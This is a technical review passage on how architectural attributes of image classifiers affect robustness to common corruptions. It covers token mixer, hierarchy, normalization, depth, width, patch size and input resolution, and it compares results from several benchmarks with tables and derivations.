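Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, tested public networks on several corruption sets with one procedure. In their main comparison of 35 networks trained on ImageNet-1k, transformers have the three lowest mCEs. Size does not fully explain this, since the transformer MaxViT-B has slightly fewer parameters than ResNeXt-101 and a lower mCE. But mCE does not adjust for clean accuracy, and the checkpoints' training recipes differ.

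The convolutional networks in the benchmark show how much a score can vary within one family.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar | mCE, 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.2 | 52.9 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 61.7 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 79.7 | 69.8 | 72.9 | 66.4 |
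| DenseNet-121 | 75.6 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 68.2 |

The six networks rank in the same order on all three test sets. This supports the earlier suggestion that differences between ordinary networks carry over to new corruptions better than differences between augmentation methods do.

Differences between designs are less stable when the checkpoints change. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, ResNeXt-50's mCE was 8.5 points lower than ResNet-50's, which suggested that the ResNeXt design improves robustness. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it is 1.8 points higher. The newer ResNet-50 checkpoint is almost 9 points better than the 2019 one, while the newer ResNeXt-50 checkpoint is slightly worse on corrupted images despite a gain of more than 2 points on clean ones. The architectures are the same, so the change must come mainly from training. Any family comparison that uses one checkpoint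 per design could reverse in the same way.

### Token mixer

Labeling a model a "transformer" is a poor substitute for recording its token mixer. Hesse and colleagues' transformer group includes FastViT, which uses convolution in its early stages and self-attention only in the last, and LeViT and CoaT-Lite, which also combine the two. Comparing token mixers requires pairs of models that match on the other attributes.

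ConvNeXt, which uses convolution, and Swin, which uses self-attention, are the most closely matched pair for comparing the two token mixers. Both are hierarchical, use layer normalization and start by cutting the image into small patches, and they come in nearly equal sizes. Multiplying retained accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of corrupted images that each model labels correctly. For the small, medium and base-sized versions, this share is about 54%, 57% and 59% for ConvNeXt and 53%, 58% and 60% for Swin. With the same training data and clean accuracy within 2 points, the token mixer changes the share by about a point, in favor of ConvNeXt at the small size and Swin at the other two.

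Another set of pairs has more closely matched training recipes. Two research groups each trained a ConvNeXt and a transformer on ImageNet-1k with adversarial examples, and Hesse and colleagues tested the resulting checkpoints.

| Research group | Convolutional network | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy | Transformer | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ConvNeXt-B | 0.77 | 0.64 | Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
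| First | ConvNeXt-L | 0.78 | 0.65 | Swin-L | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Second | ConvNeXt-T | 0.73 | 0.60 | ViT-S/16 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Second | ConvNeXt-B | 0.76 | 0.64 | ViT-B/16 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

Swin and ConvNeXt are again almost equal after adjusting for the small differences in clean accuracy. The plain vision transformers do better than ConvNeXt by 0.03 and 0.05. Self-attention alone does not seem to be the reason, because Swin also uses it but has no comparable lead, and the plain transformers differ from ConvNeXt in layout as well as token mixer. These models are specially trained, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

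The studies that Wang and colleagues review are just as divided. One found that vision transformers handle common corruptions about as well as ResNets, while another found them more robust than BiT, a modified ResNet, and attributed the difference to self-attention. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effect of self-attention needs more investigation.

For MLPs, the best comparison is between Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 in RobustART. Both are isotropic, use 16-pixel patches and layer normalization, and were trained with the same optimizer. The vision transformer scores higher on corrupted images (30.0 against 26.6), but its clean accuracy is also 4 points higher. After adjusting for clean accuracy with Taori and colleagues' line, the Mixer is ahead by about 1.6 points. Tang and colleagues also trained both networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial images. Clean accuracy rose to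 70.0% for the transformer and 68.3% for the Mixer, and their corrupted scores rose to 42.3 and 38.4. After the same adjustment, the transformer is ahead by about 1.5 points. The difference between these two token mixers is small once clean accuracy is fixed, and the training recipe can change which one is ahead.

There is less evidence on pooling. EfficientFormer, a hierarchical network designed for phones, averages neighbouring positions in most of its blocks and uses self-attention only near the end. FastViT-SA12 is also hierarchical but uses convolution where EfficientFormer uses pooling. It and the smallest EfficientFormer each have 12 million parameters, a clean accuracy of 0.81 and a retained accuracy of 0.63. Averaging therefore does no worse than learned convolution in this comparison, but the two networks also differ in other details and in training, and neither relies on pooling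 alone.

Neither Hesse and colleagues' collection nor RobustART includes state-space models. The fairest comparison on CNS-Bench is between the state-space model VMamba-B and the transformer DeiT3-B, which were equally accurate on unaltered images. VMamba-B made about 6% fewer errors on altered images, but VMamba is hierarchical and DeiT3 is isotropic, so the models also differ in layout.

No token mixer has clearly lower corruption error than the others when models are matched on clean accuracy and training data. The comparison of convolution and self-attention uses several pairs of architectures and suggests that any difference is small. Each of the other comparisons uses only one pair, which is too little to show whether there is a difference.

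### Hierarchy

Tang and colleagues noticed that the Swin Transformer behaves more like a convolutional network than like other transformers. Under their shared recipe, it is more robust than the plain vision transformer to natural corruptions but less robust to adversarial attacks. They suggest this could be due to Swin's hierarchical layout or to its self-attention, which operates within small windows, much as a convolution covers a small area. Swin may also do better on corrupted images simply because it is more accurate on clean ones. Swin-B has the fifth-highest clean accuracy of the 49 networks, while ViT-B/16 reaches only 66.7%.

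With Hesse and colleagues' scores, we can compare networks at more similar clean accuracy. All the networks in the next table were trained only on ImageNet-1k. DeiT is a vision transformer with an improved training recipe, and PiT is a hierarchical version of the vision transformer. The "masked" ViT-B/16 was first trained without labels to fill in hidden parts of the images.

| Isotropic network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy | Hierarchical network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
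|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 6 | 0.72 | 0.61 | PiT-T | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Swin-T | 28 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Swin-B | 88 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ViT-B/16, masked | 87 | 0.84 | 0.71 | Swin-B | 88 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| DeiT3-L | 304 | 0.85 | 0.82 | MaxViT-L | 212 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Only the third pair appears to favour the hierarchical network. Swin-B retains 0.05 more accuracy in that pair, but its clean accuracy is also 3 points higher, which would normally add about 0.06. Among the isotropic networks, DeiT-S has the clearest lead, retaining 0.05 more than Swin-T despite being smaller and slightly less accurate. DeiT3-L leads MaxViT-L by the same amount, but it has almost 100 million more parameters.

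The results tend to favour isotropic networks, as they did in the comparison with the adversarially trained ConvNeXts. Swin's windowed attention could also explain the result at the small size. According to Wang and colleagues, the study that led to the Robust Vision Transformer found that restricting self-attention to local areas reduces robustness. PiT helps to separate the effects of hierarchy and windowing because it is hierarchical but lets every position attend to all the others. It does almost as well as DeiT-T, which suggests that the windows matter more than the change in resolution, but this comparison covers only one pair of very small networks and is not conclusive.

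The training recipe can outweigh either effect. A standard ViT-L/16 has the same size and layout as DeiT3-L and was also trained on ImageNet-1k, but its retained accuracy is only 0.54. Comparing that checkpoint with MaxViT-L would make hierarchy look highly beneficial. The evidence that hierarchy has an effect at fixed accuracy and data is therefore weak, and it points to a small disadvantage for hierarchical networks.

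### Normalization

Normalization has the clearest mechanism of the three attributes. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation that a batch normalization layer has stored for a channel. Suppose that a corruption changes a channel's value from $x$ to $ax + b$, where $a$ is positive. The layer's output then becomes $(ax + b - \mu)/\sigma$, which differs from what the later layers learned to expect. If the network instead computes the statistics from images with the same corruption, the mean is $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation is $a\sigma$, so the change cancels out:

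$$\frac{(ax + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Real corruptions change the values in more complicated ways, but recomputing the statistics still helps considerably. Wang and colleagues collect published results for ResNet-50, in which adapting the statistics to the test images gives an mCE of 64.9 and combining training and test statistics gives 62.2. The ordinary ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's study had 76.7. Since neither method changes the learned weights, much of the network's error on corrupted images seems to come from outdated statistics. The correction needs a batch of similarly corrupted images, because a single image does not give reliable estimates. The results also should not be included in an ordinary ranking, where each model labels images without adapting to them.

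Layer normalization has no stored averages to go out of date. In a transformer, it normally averages over the channels at one position, which removes $a$ and $b$ only if they are the same for all channels. A corruption that strengthens some channels and weakens others therefore still alters the output. The mechanism is a reason to expect some advantage over batch normalization, but it does not show how large that advantage would be.

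Public collections include the VGG networks, an early convolutional series, with and without batch normalization at four depths, which makes for a good matched comparison. The scores are from Hesse and colleagues.

| Network | Clean accuracy without normalization | Retained accuracy without normalization | Clean accuracy with batch normalization | Retained accuracy with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
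| VGG-11 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| VGG-13 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| VGG-19 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Batch normalization raises retained accuracy at every depth, by 0.05 on average. It also raises clean accuracy by about 1.5 points, which accounts for roughly 0.02 of the gain in retained accuracy. The rest of the gain is less certain, because comparisons at equal clean accuracy give different results. VGG-13 with batch normalization has the same clean accuracy as VGG-16 without it, and both retain 0.40. VGG-11 with batch normalization matches plain VGG-13 in clean accuracy, but the first retains 0.42 and the second 0.37. Batch normalization therefore does not seem to harm robustness compared with using no normalization, despite its stored statistics, and it may help slightly.

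The choice between batch and layer normalization matters more for current designs, but none of the three large comparisons isolates it. A few networks depart from the usual pairing of normalization with architecture family, which allows a rough check. The next table shows each combination of the two normalization types and two token mixers, using hierarchical networks from Hesse and colleagues' collection that have similar clean accuracy and were all trained on ImageNet-1k.

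| Network | Main token mixer | Normalization | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | Convolution | Batch | 22 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | Layer | 29 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| LeViT-256 | Self-attention | Batch | 19 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Swin V2-T | Self-attention | Layer | 28 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The four scores are almost identical, so neither attribute shows an advantage here. But the training recipes differ, each combination has only one network, and other networks would give less similar scores. EfficientNet-B3, for example, has batch normalization and a clean accuracy of 0.82 but retains only 0.53.

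Group normalization, used in BiT, shows no advantage either. BiT's ResNet-101, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, has a clean accuracy of 0.82 and retains 0.61. EfficientNetV2-S, with batch normalization and the same pretraining data, has a clean accuracy of 0.83 and retains 0.68. Clean accuracy would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.07 difference in retention, but the networks also differ in many ways besides normalization. It therefore remains unclear whether layer or group normalization lowers corruption error at fixed accuracy and data. Training the same networks with each type of normalization under the same recipe would test this directly.

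## Depth, width and parameter count

Larger networks usually make fewer errors on corrupted images, but a network can be larger because it is deeper, wider or both. The effects of depth and width are hard to separate in public collections because developers tend to increase them together. The base and large vision transformers, for example, differ in both, and EfficientNet's scaling rule raises depth, width and input size together. In a regression of corruption error on depth and width, a correlation of 0.9 between the two would make the standard error of each coefficient about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated.

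A few published series of models change one attribute at a time, apart from minor details such as the number of attention heads. The next table uses scores from Hesse and colleagues. The expected gain is the rise in retained accuracy that Taori and colleagues' line predicts from the change in clean accuracy.

| Step | What grows | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy | Expected gain | Actual gain |
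|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 | Depth | 0.76 to 0.77 | 0.51 to 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Wide ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-101 | Depth | 0.78 to 0.79 | 0.54 to 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-S | Depth | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Swin-T to Swin-S | Depth | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-50 | Width | 0.76 to 0.78 | 0.51 to 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
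| ResNet-101 to Wide ResNet-101 | Width | 0.77 to 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt-S to ConvNeXt-B | Width | 0.84 to 0.84 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Swin-S to Swin-B | Width | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.70 to 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| DeiT-S to DeiT-B | Width | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Extra depth seems to reduce corruption error slightly more than clean accuracy predicts, and extra width about as much or slightly less. But the two largest discrepancies involve ResNet-101, so one unusually robust checkpoint could explain them. The others are small enough to come from rounding, since a one-point error in the change in clean accuracy shifts the expected gain by about 0.02.

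### Networks that share weights

A better test would vary depth and width separately in many networks trained on the same data with the same recipe. Training thousands of vision transformers one by one would take a lot of compute, so *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ho, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used supernets. A supernet is one large network that contains many smaller ones, called subnetworks. Researchers train the supernet once and then extract the subnetworks with their weights already trained.

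Ho and colleagues built the OoD-ViT-NAS benchmark by drawing 1,000 subnetworks at random from each of three existing supernets, AutoFormer-Tiny, Small and Base.

| Supernet | Width | Depth | Attention heads per block | MLP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 192, 216 or 240 | 12 to 14 | 3 or 4 | 3.5 or 4 |
| Small | 320, 384 or 448 | 12 to 14 | 5 to 7 | 3, 3.5 or 4 |
| Base | 528, 576 or 624 | 14 to 16 | 8 to 10 | 3, 3.5 or 4 |

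Attention heads are separate attention calculations that run in parallel within a block. The MLP ratio is the size of the hidden layer in a block's fully connected part divided by the network's width. The number of heads and the MLP ratio can differ from block to block, but the width, which Ho and colleagues call the embedding dimension, is the same throughout a network.

In AutoFormer-Small, a subnetwork with a width of 320 uses the first 320 of the supernet's 448 channels, and one with a depth of 12 uses the first 12 of the supernet's 14 blocks. Each training step updates only the weights of one randomly chosen subnetwork. All the subnetworks therefore share the same training images and recipe, which removes two of the main problems with public collections.

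Sharing weights may still favour some subnetworks over others. If training picks the three widths equally often, the first 320 channels are updated at every step, the next 64 at two-thirds of the steps and the last 64 at one-third. The widest networks therefore contain some less-trained weights, which could hide part of the benefit of width. But the narrowest networks use weights that must also work inside wider ones, which could put them at a disadvantage. It isn't clear which effect is larger. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which subnetworks did as well as networks trained alone, or better, but that work mainly concerned clean accuracy.

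The 1,000 subnetworks from one supernet also come from a single training run, so they are far from independent. The large sample makes the correlations precise for that supernet, but a supernet trained with a different random seed might give somewhat different correlations.

### Which attributes go with higher accuracy

Ho and colleagues tested all 3,000 networks on ImageNet-C and seven other sets, using 224-pixel images and the same pixel scaling throughout. The tests took 3,900 hours of processor time, about three-quarters of it for ImageNet-C. They then calculated Kendall's tau between each attribute and accuracy, and the values below are averages over the test sets.

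| Attribute | Networks compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Small, with the other attributes nearly fixed | 0.65 |
| Depth | All three supernets | 0.19 |
| MLP ratio | All three supernets | 0.09 |
| Attention heads | All three supernets | 0.07 |

For the first row, they kept only networks with 13 blocks, an average of about 6 heads and an average MLP ratio of about 3.5. Width also had the highest correlation of the four attributes across all the networks. With width fixed at 384 instead, depth correlated only weakly with accuracy.

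Width and depth each take only three values in a supernet, so many pairs of networks are tied on one or the other. If Ho and colleagues used the common version of tau that adjusts for ties, and the three values are equally frequent, a tau of 0.65 means that the wider network does better in about 90% of the pairs that differ in width, and a tau of 0.19 means that the deeper one does better in about 62% of those that differ in depth.

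Width may have the stronger correlation partly because it varies more. In the Small supernet, it rises by 40% from the narrowest network to the widest, while depth rises by only 17%. The difference in parameters is greater still. Let $w$ be the width, $q$ the combined size of the attention heads and $r$ the MLP ratio. Leaving out minor terms, one block has

$$4wq + 2rw^2$$

parameters. With six heads, $q$ is 384, and with $r = 3.5$ a block has about 1.21 million parameters at a width of 320 and 2.09 million at 448. Widening the network therefore adds about 73% to its blocks, whereas going from 12 to 14 blocks adds 17%. A fair comparison of the two attributes would give each the same increase in parameters.

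The low correlations for heads and MLP ratio have a similar cause. Each block has its own value, and high and low values tend to cancel out across the network. If a network has 13 blocks and each is equally likely to have a ratio of 3, 3.5 or 4, the average falls between 3.39 and 3.61 about two-thirds of the time. Differences this small are very unlikely to have a visible effect. Ho and colleagues also tested 108 more networks, changing the number of heads or the MLP ratio in one block at a time, and found that accuracy rose for some blocks and fell for others.

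The effect of width is also uneven. In the Small supernet, the accuracies form two clusters. Most networks with a width of 320 are in the lower cluster, and those with widths of 384 and 448 tend to be in the upper one. Going from 320 to 384 therefore seems to matter more than going from 384 to 448, which a regression with a single slope for width would not capture.

### How far the averages apply to ImageNet-C

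The correlations for the four attributes combine very different kinds of tests. Ho and colleagues' results for parameter count show how much the choice of test set matters.

| Test set | Contents | Kendall's tau with parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because they fool classifiers | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery and other renditions | 0.48 |
| ImageNet-P | Sequences of slightly altered images | 0.45 |
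| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 0.43 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Photographs with the texture of artworks | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-O | Objects from outside the 1,000 categories | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-C | Corrupted photographs | 0.27 |
| ImageNet-D | Difficult images from a generator | −0.08 |

The average is 0.36 and the ImageNet-C value is lower, so the average for width may also overstate its correlation with accuracy on corrupted images. Ho and colleagues do report that wider networks did better on most types of shift.

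They also tested their conclusion about width outside the supernets. They trained a base-sized vision transformer with 32-pixel patches on 100 ImageNet classes, increased one attribute at a time, and tested each version on ImageNet-R.

| Change | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 41.6 |
| Width from 768 to 840 | 98.6 | 48.3 |
| Heads from 12 to 128 | 87.5 | 43.5 |
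| MLP ratio from 4 to 5 | 101.7 | 42.6 |
| Depth from 12 to 16 | 115.9 | 37.8 |

These networks have separate weights, so weight sharing cannot explain the result. But each row represents a single network, and a gain of 6.7 points from 9% more width is surprisingly large. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show how much of the gain is chance. The paintings and embroidery in ImageNet-R are also a different problem from noise or blur. The advantage was smaller in a comparison using the Swin Transformer, where widening Swin-T to 49.9 million parameters gave 48.3% on ImageNet-R and doubling its depth, to 49.6 million parameters, gave 47.8%.

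Ho and colleagues suggest that wider networks learn more from fine, high-frequency detail. They removed the low-frequency content from ImageNet-R images and found that wider networks labelled more of the filtered images correctly, while increasing the other attributes did not help. The wider networks' advantage on filtered images may only reflect their higher accuracy on ImageNet-R in general. The explanation also fits noise corruptions poorly, because noise damages the detail that wider networks are supposed to use.

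### Width at equal clean accuracy

Ho and colleagues show that networks with similar clean accuracy can differ considerably on other test sets. Clean accuracy varies by 1.06 points among the Tiny networks, 2.25 among the Small and 0.56 among the Base, while the range on the other test sets averages 3.81, 4.86 and 2.74 points, respectively. They do not test whether width still predicts corrupted accuracy when clean accuracy is fixed.

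However, accuracy normally varies more under corruption than on clean images. On Taori and colleagues' line, each extra point of clean accuracy near 81% corresponds to about 2.3 extra points of corrupted accuracy. A clean range of 2.25 points would therefore give a corrupted range of about 5 points even if no network were unusually robust. The ranges for Tiny and Base are wider than this explains, but they include ImageNet-D, on which accuracy varies by 8 to 10 points. ImageNet-D has only about 4,800 images, so chance widens its range more than ImageNet-C's.

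In the Small supernet, the range of accuracy on ImageNet-C also widens as the corruption becomes more severe. Ho and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more under stronger shifts. Part of the widening may come from measuring the range in percentage points. Two networks whose accuracies differ by 0.2 on the logit scale are about 3 points apart when their accuracy is near 80%, and 5 points apart when it is near 50%.

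They also found that clean accuracy was a fairly weak guide to accuracy on every set except ImageNet-P, whose images are only slightly altered. When they divided the Small supernet's networks into 30 groups by parameter count, the network with the best clean accuracy in each group was generally not the best under shift. Both results are partly due to the narrow range of clean accuracy. Suppose that for 5% of the clean images, only one of two Base networks is right. The chance error in the difference between their accuracies is then about 0.1 points, almost a fifth of the whole range. A network can therefore have the best clean accuracy in its group partly by luck, which would not carry over to other images.

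A partial correlation would answer the question about width more directly. It measures how closely an attribute $X$ follows corrupted accuracy $C$ after removing what each shares with clean accuracy $A$:

$$r_{XC \cdot A} = \frac{r_{XC} - r_{XA}\, r_{AC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{XA}^2)(1 - r_{AC}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation can also be computed with Kendall's tau in place of $r$. Averaged over three supernets, parameter count has a tau of 0.46 with clean accuracy and 0.27 with accuracy on ImageNet-C. Its partial correlation with ImageNet-C accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, is then positive only if the tau between the two accuracies is below about 0.58. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy as relatively weak, so parameter count probably has some predictive value beyond clean accuracy. But these averages are too crude to settle this, and the same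 calculation for width needs correlations specific to ImageNet-C.

A researcher could answer the question without any new training by fitting one regression per supernet that predicts corrupted accuracy from clean accuracy, width and depth. The benchmark's public files list every network's attributes, its clean accuracy, and its accuracy on each corruption type at each severity.

### RobustART's searched networks

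Tang and colleagues retrained 49 standard architectures and also trained three supernets, from which they extracted about 1,200 subnetworks. One supernet was based on MobileNetV3 (a small convolutional network for phones) and the other two on ResNets with different kinds of block. Half of the subnetworks varied in overall size. For the other half, they changed one factor at a time, taking 50 subnetworks per supernet for each of four factors. The factors were depth, input size, the size of the convolutions and the expand ratio, which sets the width inside a block.

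Within each supernet, larger networks were more robust to what Tang and colleagues call natural noise, a category that includes ImageNet-C. The depth of the whole network had no clear relationship with robustness, though making the last stage deeper improved resistance to adversarial attacks. Tang and colleagues highlight no effect of the expand ratio. They did not hold clean accuracy fixed, so the larger networks may have been more robust only because they were better classifiers.

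In most of the standard architecture families, larger models also did better on both clean and corrupted images. In three lightweight families, MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, larger models were not always more robust. The shared training recipe may be partly responsible. Changing the optimizer from SGD to AdamW raised the largest MobileNetV3's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5, so the original recipe suited that model poorly.

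In Hesse and colleagues' scores, ShuffleNetV2 does become more robust with width. From the narrowest of its four versions to the widest, clean accuracy is 0.61, 0.69, 0.73 and 0.76, and retained accuracy is 0.36, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.55. This 0.19 rise in retained accuracy is no more than the gain in clean accuracy would suggest, since Taori and colleagues' line predicts a rise of 0.21. The two widest versions were also trained with a newer recipe, so width is not the only difference.

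### Parameter count as a predictor

Parameter count combines depth and width in a single number that is easy to find for any checkpoint. Within the AutoFormer supernets, it predicts accuracy on ImageNet-C weakly, with a tau of 0.27. Ho and colleagues tried seven published formulas that score a network before training, and the best of these more elaborate methods reached only 0.25.

The effect of size can depend on the amount of training data. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers of 86 to 632 million parameters with ResNets of 23 to 965 million. When the transformers were trained on ImageNet-1k alone, larger ones were no more accurate on ImageNet-C. With pretraining on ImageNet-21k or on JFT-300M, Google's set of 300 million images, larger transformers did better. Transformers also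 gained more from extra size than ResNets did with JFT-300M, but not with ImageNet-21k. Clean accuracy followed much the same pattern, so these results do not show that size helps beyond its effect on clean accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues' correlations allow a rough adjustment across all 326 models. The rank correlation is 0.44 between parameter count and retained accuracy, 0.31 between parameter count and clean accuracy, and 0.62 between clean and retained accuracy. The partial correlation is therefore

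$$\frac{0.44 - 0.31 \times 0.62}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.31^2)(1 - 0.62^2)}} \approx 0.33$$

Larger models in this collection tend to retain more accuracy even when clean accuracy is equal. In Kirupakaran's result for image size, by contrast, parameter count added almost nothing once the regression included clean accuracy.

Differences in training data may inflate the 0.33, because the calculation does not hold data fixed and larger models may have been trained on more of it. The collection's models that match images with text may also inflate it, because their parameter counts include a language network that does not process the image. In Hesse and colleagues' comparison, these models average 275 million parameters and the corresponding standard models 152 million. They have lower clean accuracy (0.74 against 0.81) but nearly the same retained accuracy (0.60 against 0.62), so they look both large and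 robust for their clean accuracy.

Some of the scores are also doubtful. The collection has 57 checkpoints from three related training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, and their average retained accuracy is only 0.04 to 0.06. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these recipes fit the training images too closely, but a preprocessing error is more likely, as with RegNetY-4GF. At those scores, the models would label fewer than 5% of corrupted images correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues' mCE for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy corresponds to about 46%. About half of the 57 checkpoints have 25 million parameters or fewer, so their low scores probably strengthen the measured link between size and robustness.

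Near-duplicates add further uncertainty. With the design effect of 8.2 from the earlier example, the 326 models would carry as much information as about 40 independent ones. The standard error of the partial correlation would then be about 0.15, so 0.33 would be only about two standard errors above zero. Hesse and colleagues also found that parameter count was more closely related to the other qualities among transformers than among convolutional networks.

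## Stem size, input resolution and pooling

Depth and width describe the body of a network. Three other attributes take effect before the image reaches most of the body: the size of the stem's filters, the size of the input, and the way the stem lowers the resolution. The broadest evidence on all three comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested 1,174 timm models. They compared models that share a training tag but differ in one attribute, and scored each model by its rank difference, the change in its rank when the images are noisy.

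In the reported results, models move up the ranking under noise if they have larger stem filters, smaller input images, or average pooling instead of max pooling. Vision transformers trained with labels also do better than those pretrained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The largest gain in accuracy, 21.6 points, came from changing the constants that rescale a CLIP model's pixels.

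These findings all concern Gaussian noise. The version accepted for ICML 2026 adds "Against Gaussian Noise" to the title, and Kim and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to weather effects, sensor faults, adversarial attacks, or fields such as medical imaging. This seriously limits what the findings show about ImageNet-C as a whole, because model rankings differ between corruption types.

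### How a stem can average out noise

A stem filter multiplies each pixel it covers by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel carries independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the sum has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2$. A filter that simply averages a square of $k$ by $k$ pixels has $k^2$ weights of $1/k^2$ each, so the variance is

$$\sigma^2 \cdot k^2 \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}$$

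Averaging over 16 by 16 pixels divides the noise variance by 256, and averaging over 32 by 32 divides it by 1,024. Kim and colleagues prove that the variance falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$ for any $k$ by $k$ filter that suppresses fine detail strongly enough. By the same argument, smoothing an image and then shrinking it by a factor $s$ reduces the noise variance roughly in proportion to $1/s^2$.

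The proof applies only to smoothing filters. Simulations with plain averages and Gaussian filters match the theory closely, but a trained stem also contains filters that respond to edges and textures. For those filters, the strength of the noise relative to the signal matters, which the theorem does not address. A base-sized vision transformer with 16-pixel patches turns 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values into 768 channel values, so its stem could pass on everything in the patch, including the noise. With 32-pixel patches, it has to reduce 3,072 values to 768, so some filtering is unavoidable, although the stem may also lose detail that helps identify the object.

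Kim and colleagues extend the theory to two other kinds of noise. Shot noise is stronger in bright areas, but averaging reduces it in the same proportion. Impulse noise is harder to remove. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels turn black or white at random in an area of brightness $\bar{x}$ (between 0 and 1), the average shifts by $q(1/2 - \bar{x})$ however large the filter is. Averaging also does not reduce a uniform change in brightness, because the average shifts as much as the pixels do. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a benefit from large stems on several of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

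### Patch size in matched transformers

A vision transformer's patch size is the size of its stem's filters. Kim and colleagues' scores include nine pairs of base-sized transformers with the same training tag and input size but different patch sizes. Their scores also give each model's retained accuracy. In the table, "12k" is a subset of ImageNet-21k with about 12,000 categories, and each cell lists the model with 16-pixel patches first and the one with 32-pixel patches second.

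| Training | Input side (pixels) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 224 | 62.2 / 58.4 | 78.6 / 78.0 | −375 / −506 |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 224 | 71.2 / 65.3 | 84.2 / 80.9 | −65 / −327 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 1k | 224 | 67.1 / 63.9 | 78.6 / 78.0 | +158 / −163 |
| CLIP (LAION), then 1k | 224 | 67.9 / 63.1 | 79.4 / 76.4 | +143 / −54 |
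| CLIP (LAION), then 12k and 1k | 224 | 71.2 / 65.6 | 82.7 / 78.7 | +75 / −33 |
| ImageNet-1k | 384 | 60.2 / 59.7 | 74.3 / 75.7 | −152 / −354 |
| ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 384 | 70.9 / 63.7 | 82.4 / 76.4 | +79 / +25 |
| CLIP (OpenAI), then 12k and 1k | 384 | 69.1 / 68.4 | 79.4 / 80.3 | +208 / +102 |
| CLIP (LAION), then 12k and 1k | 384 | 70.4 / 65.6 | 80.7 / 76.8 | +172 / +203 |

The model with 16-pixel patches labels more noisy images correctly than the 32-pixel model in all nine pairs, and it retains more of its accuracy in seven. But the 32-pixel model does better on rank difference in eight of the nine pairs.

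The second pair shows how this can happen. Going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowers clean accuracy by 3.82 points (from 84.53% to 80.71%) and noisy accuracy by 5.88 points (from 71.19% to 65.31%). But the two models are 462 places apart in the clean ranking (257th and 719th) and only 200 places apart in the noisy ranking (192nd and 392nd). The middle of the clean ranking is crowded, with about 120 places between the two models for each point of accuracy, and noise spreads the models out to about 34 places per point. The 32-pixel model therefore appears to gain 262 places on the 16-pixel model, although it has fallen further behind in accuracy.

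Kim and colleagues defend rank difference with a simple model in which each network's accuracy falls linearly as noise increases. A network whose accuracy falls more slowly overtakes those whose accuracy falls faster, and rank difference counts how many it overtakes. They caution against interpreting its absolute value and recommend comparing pairs of models instead. However, the count also depends on how many competitors have similar accuracy, which differs between the two models in a pair. In the example, accuracy falls by 13.3 points for the 16-pixel model and 15.4 for the 32-pixel model, yet the 32-pixel model has the better rank difference.

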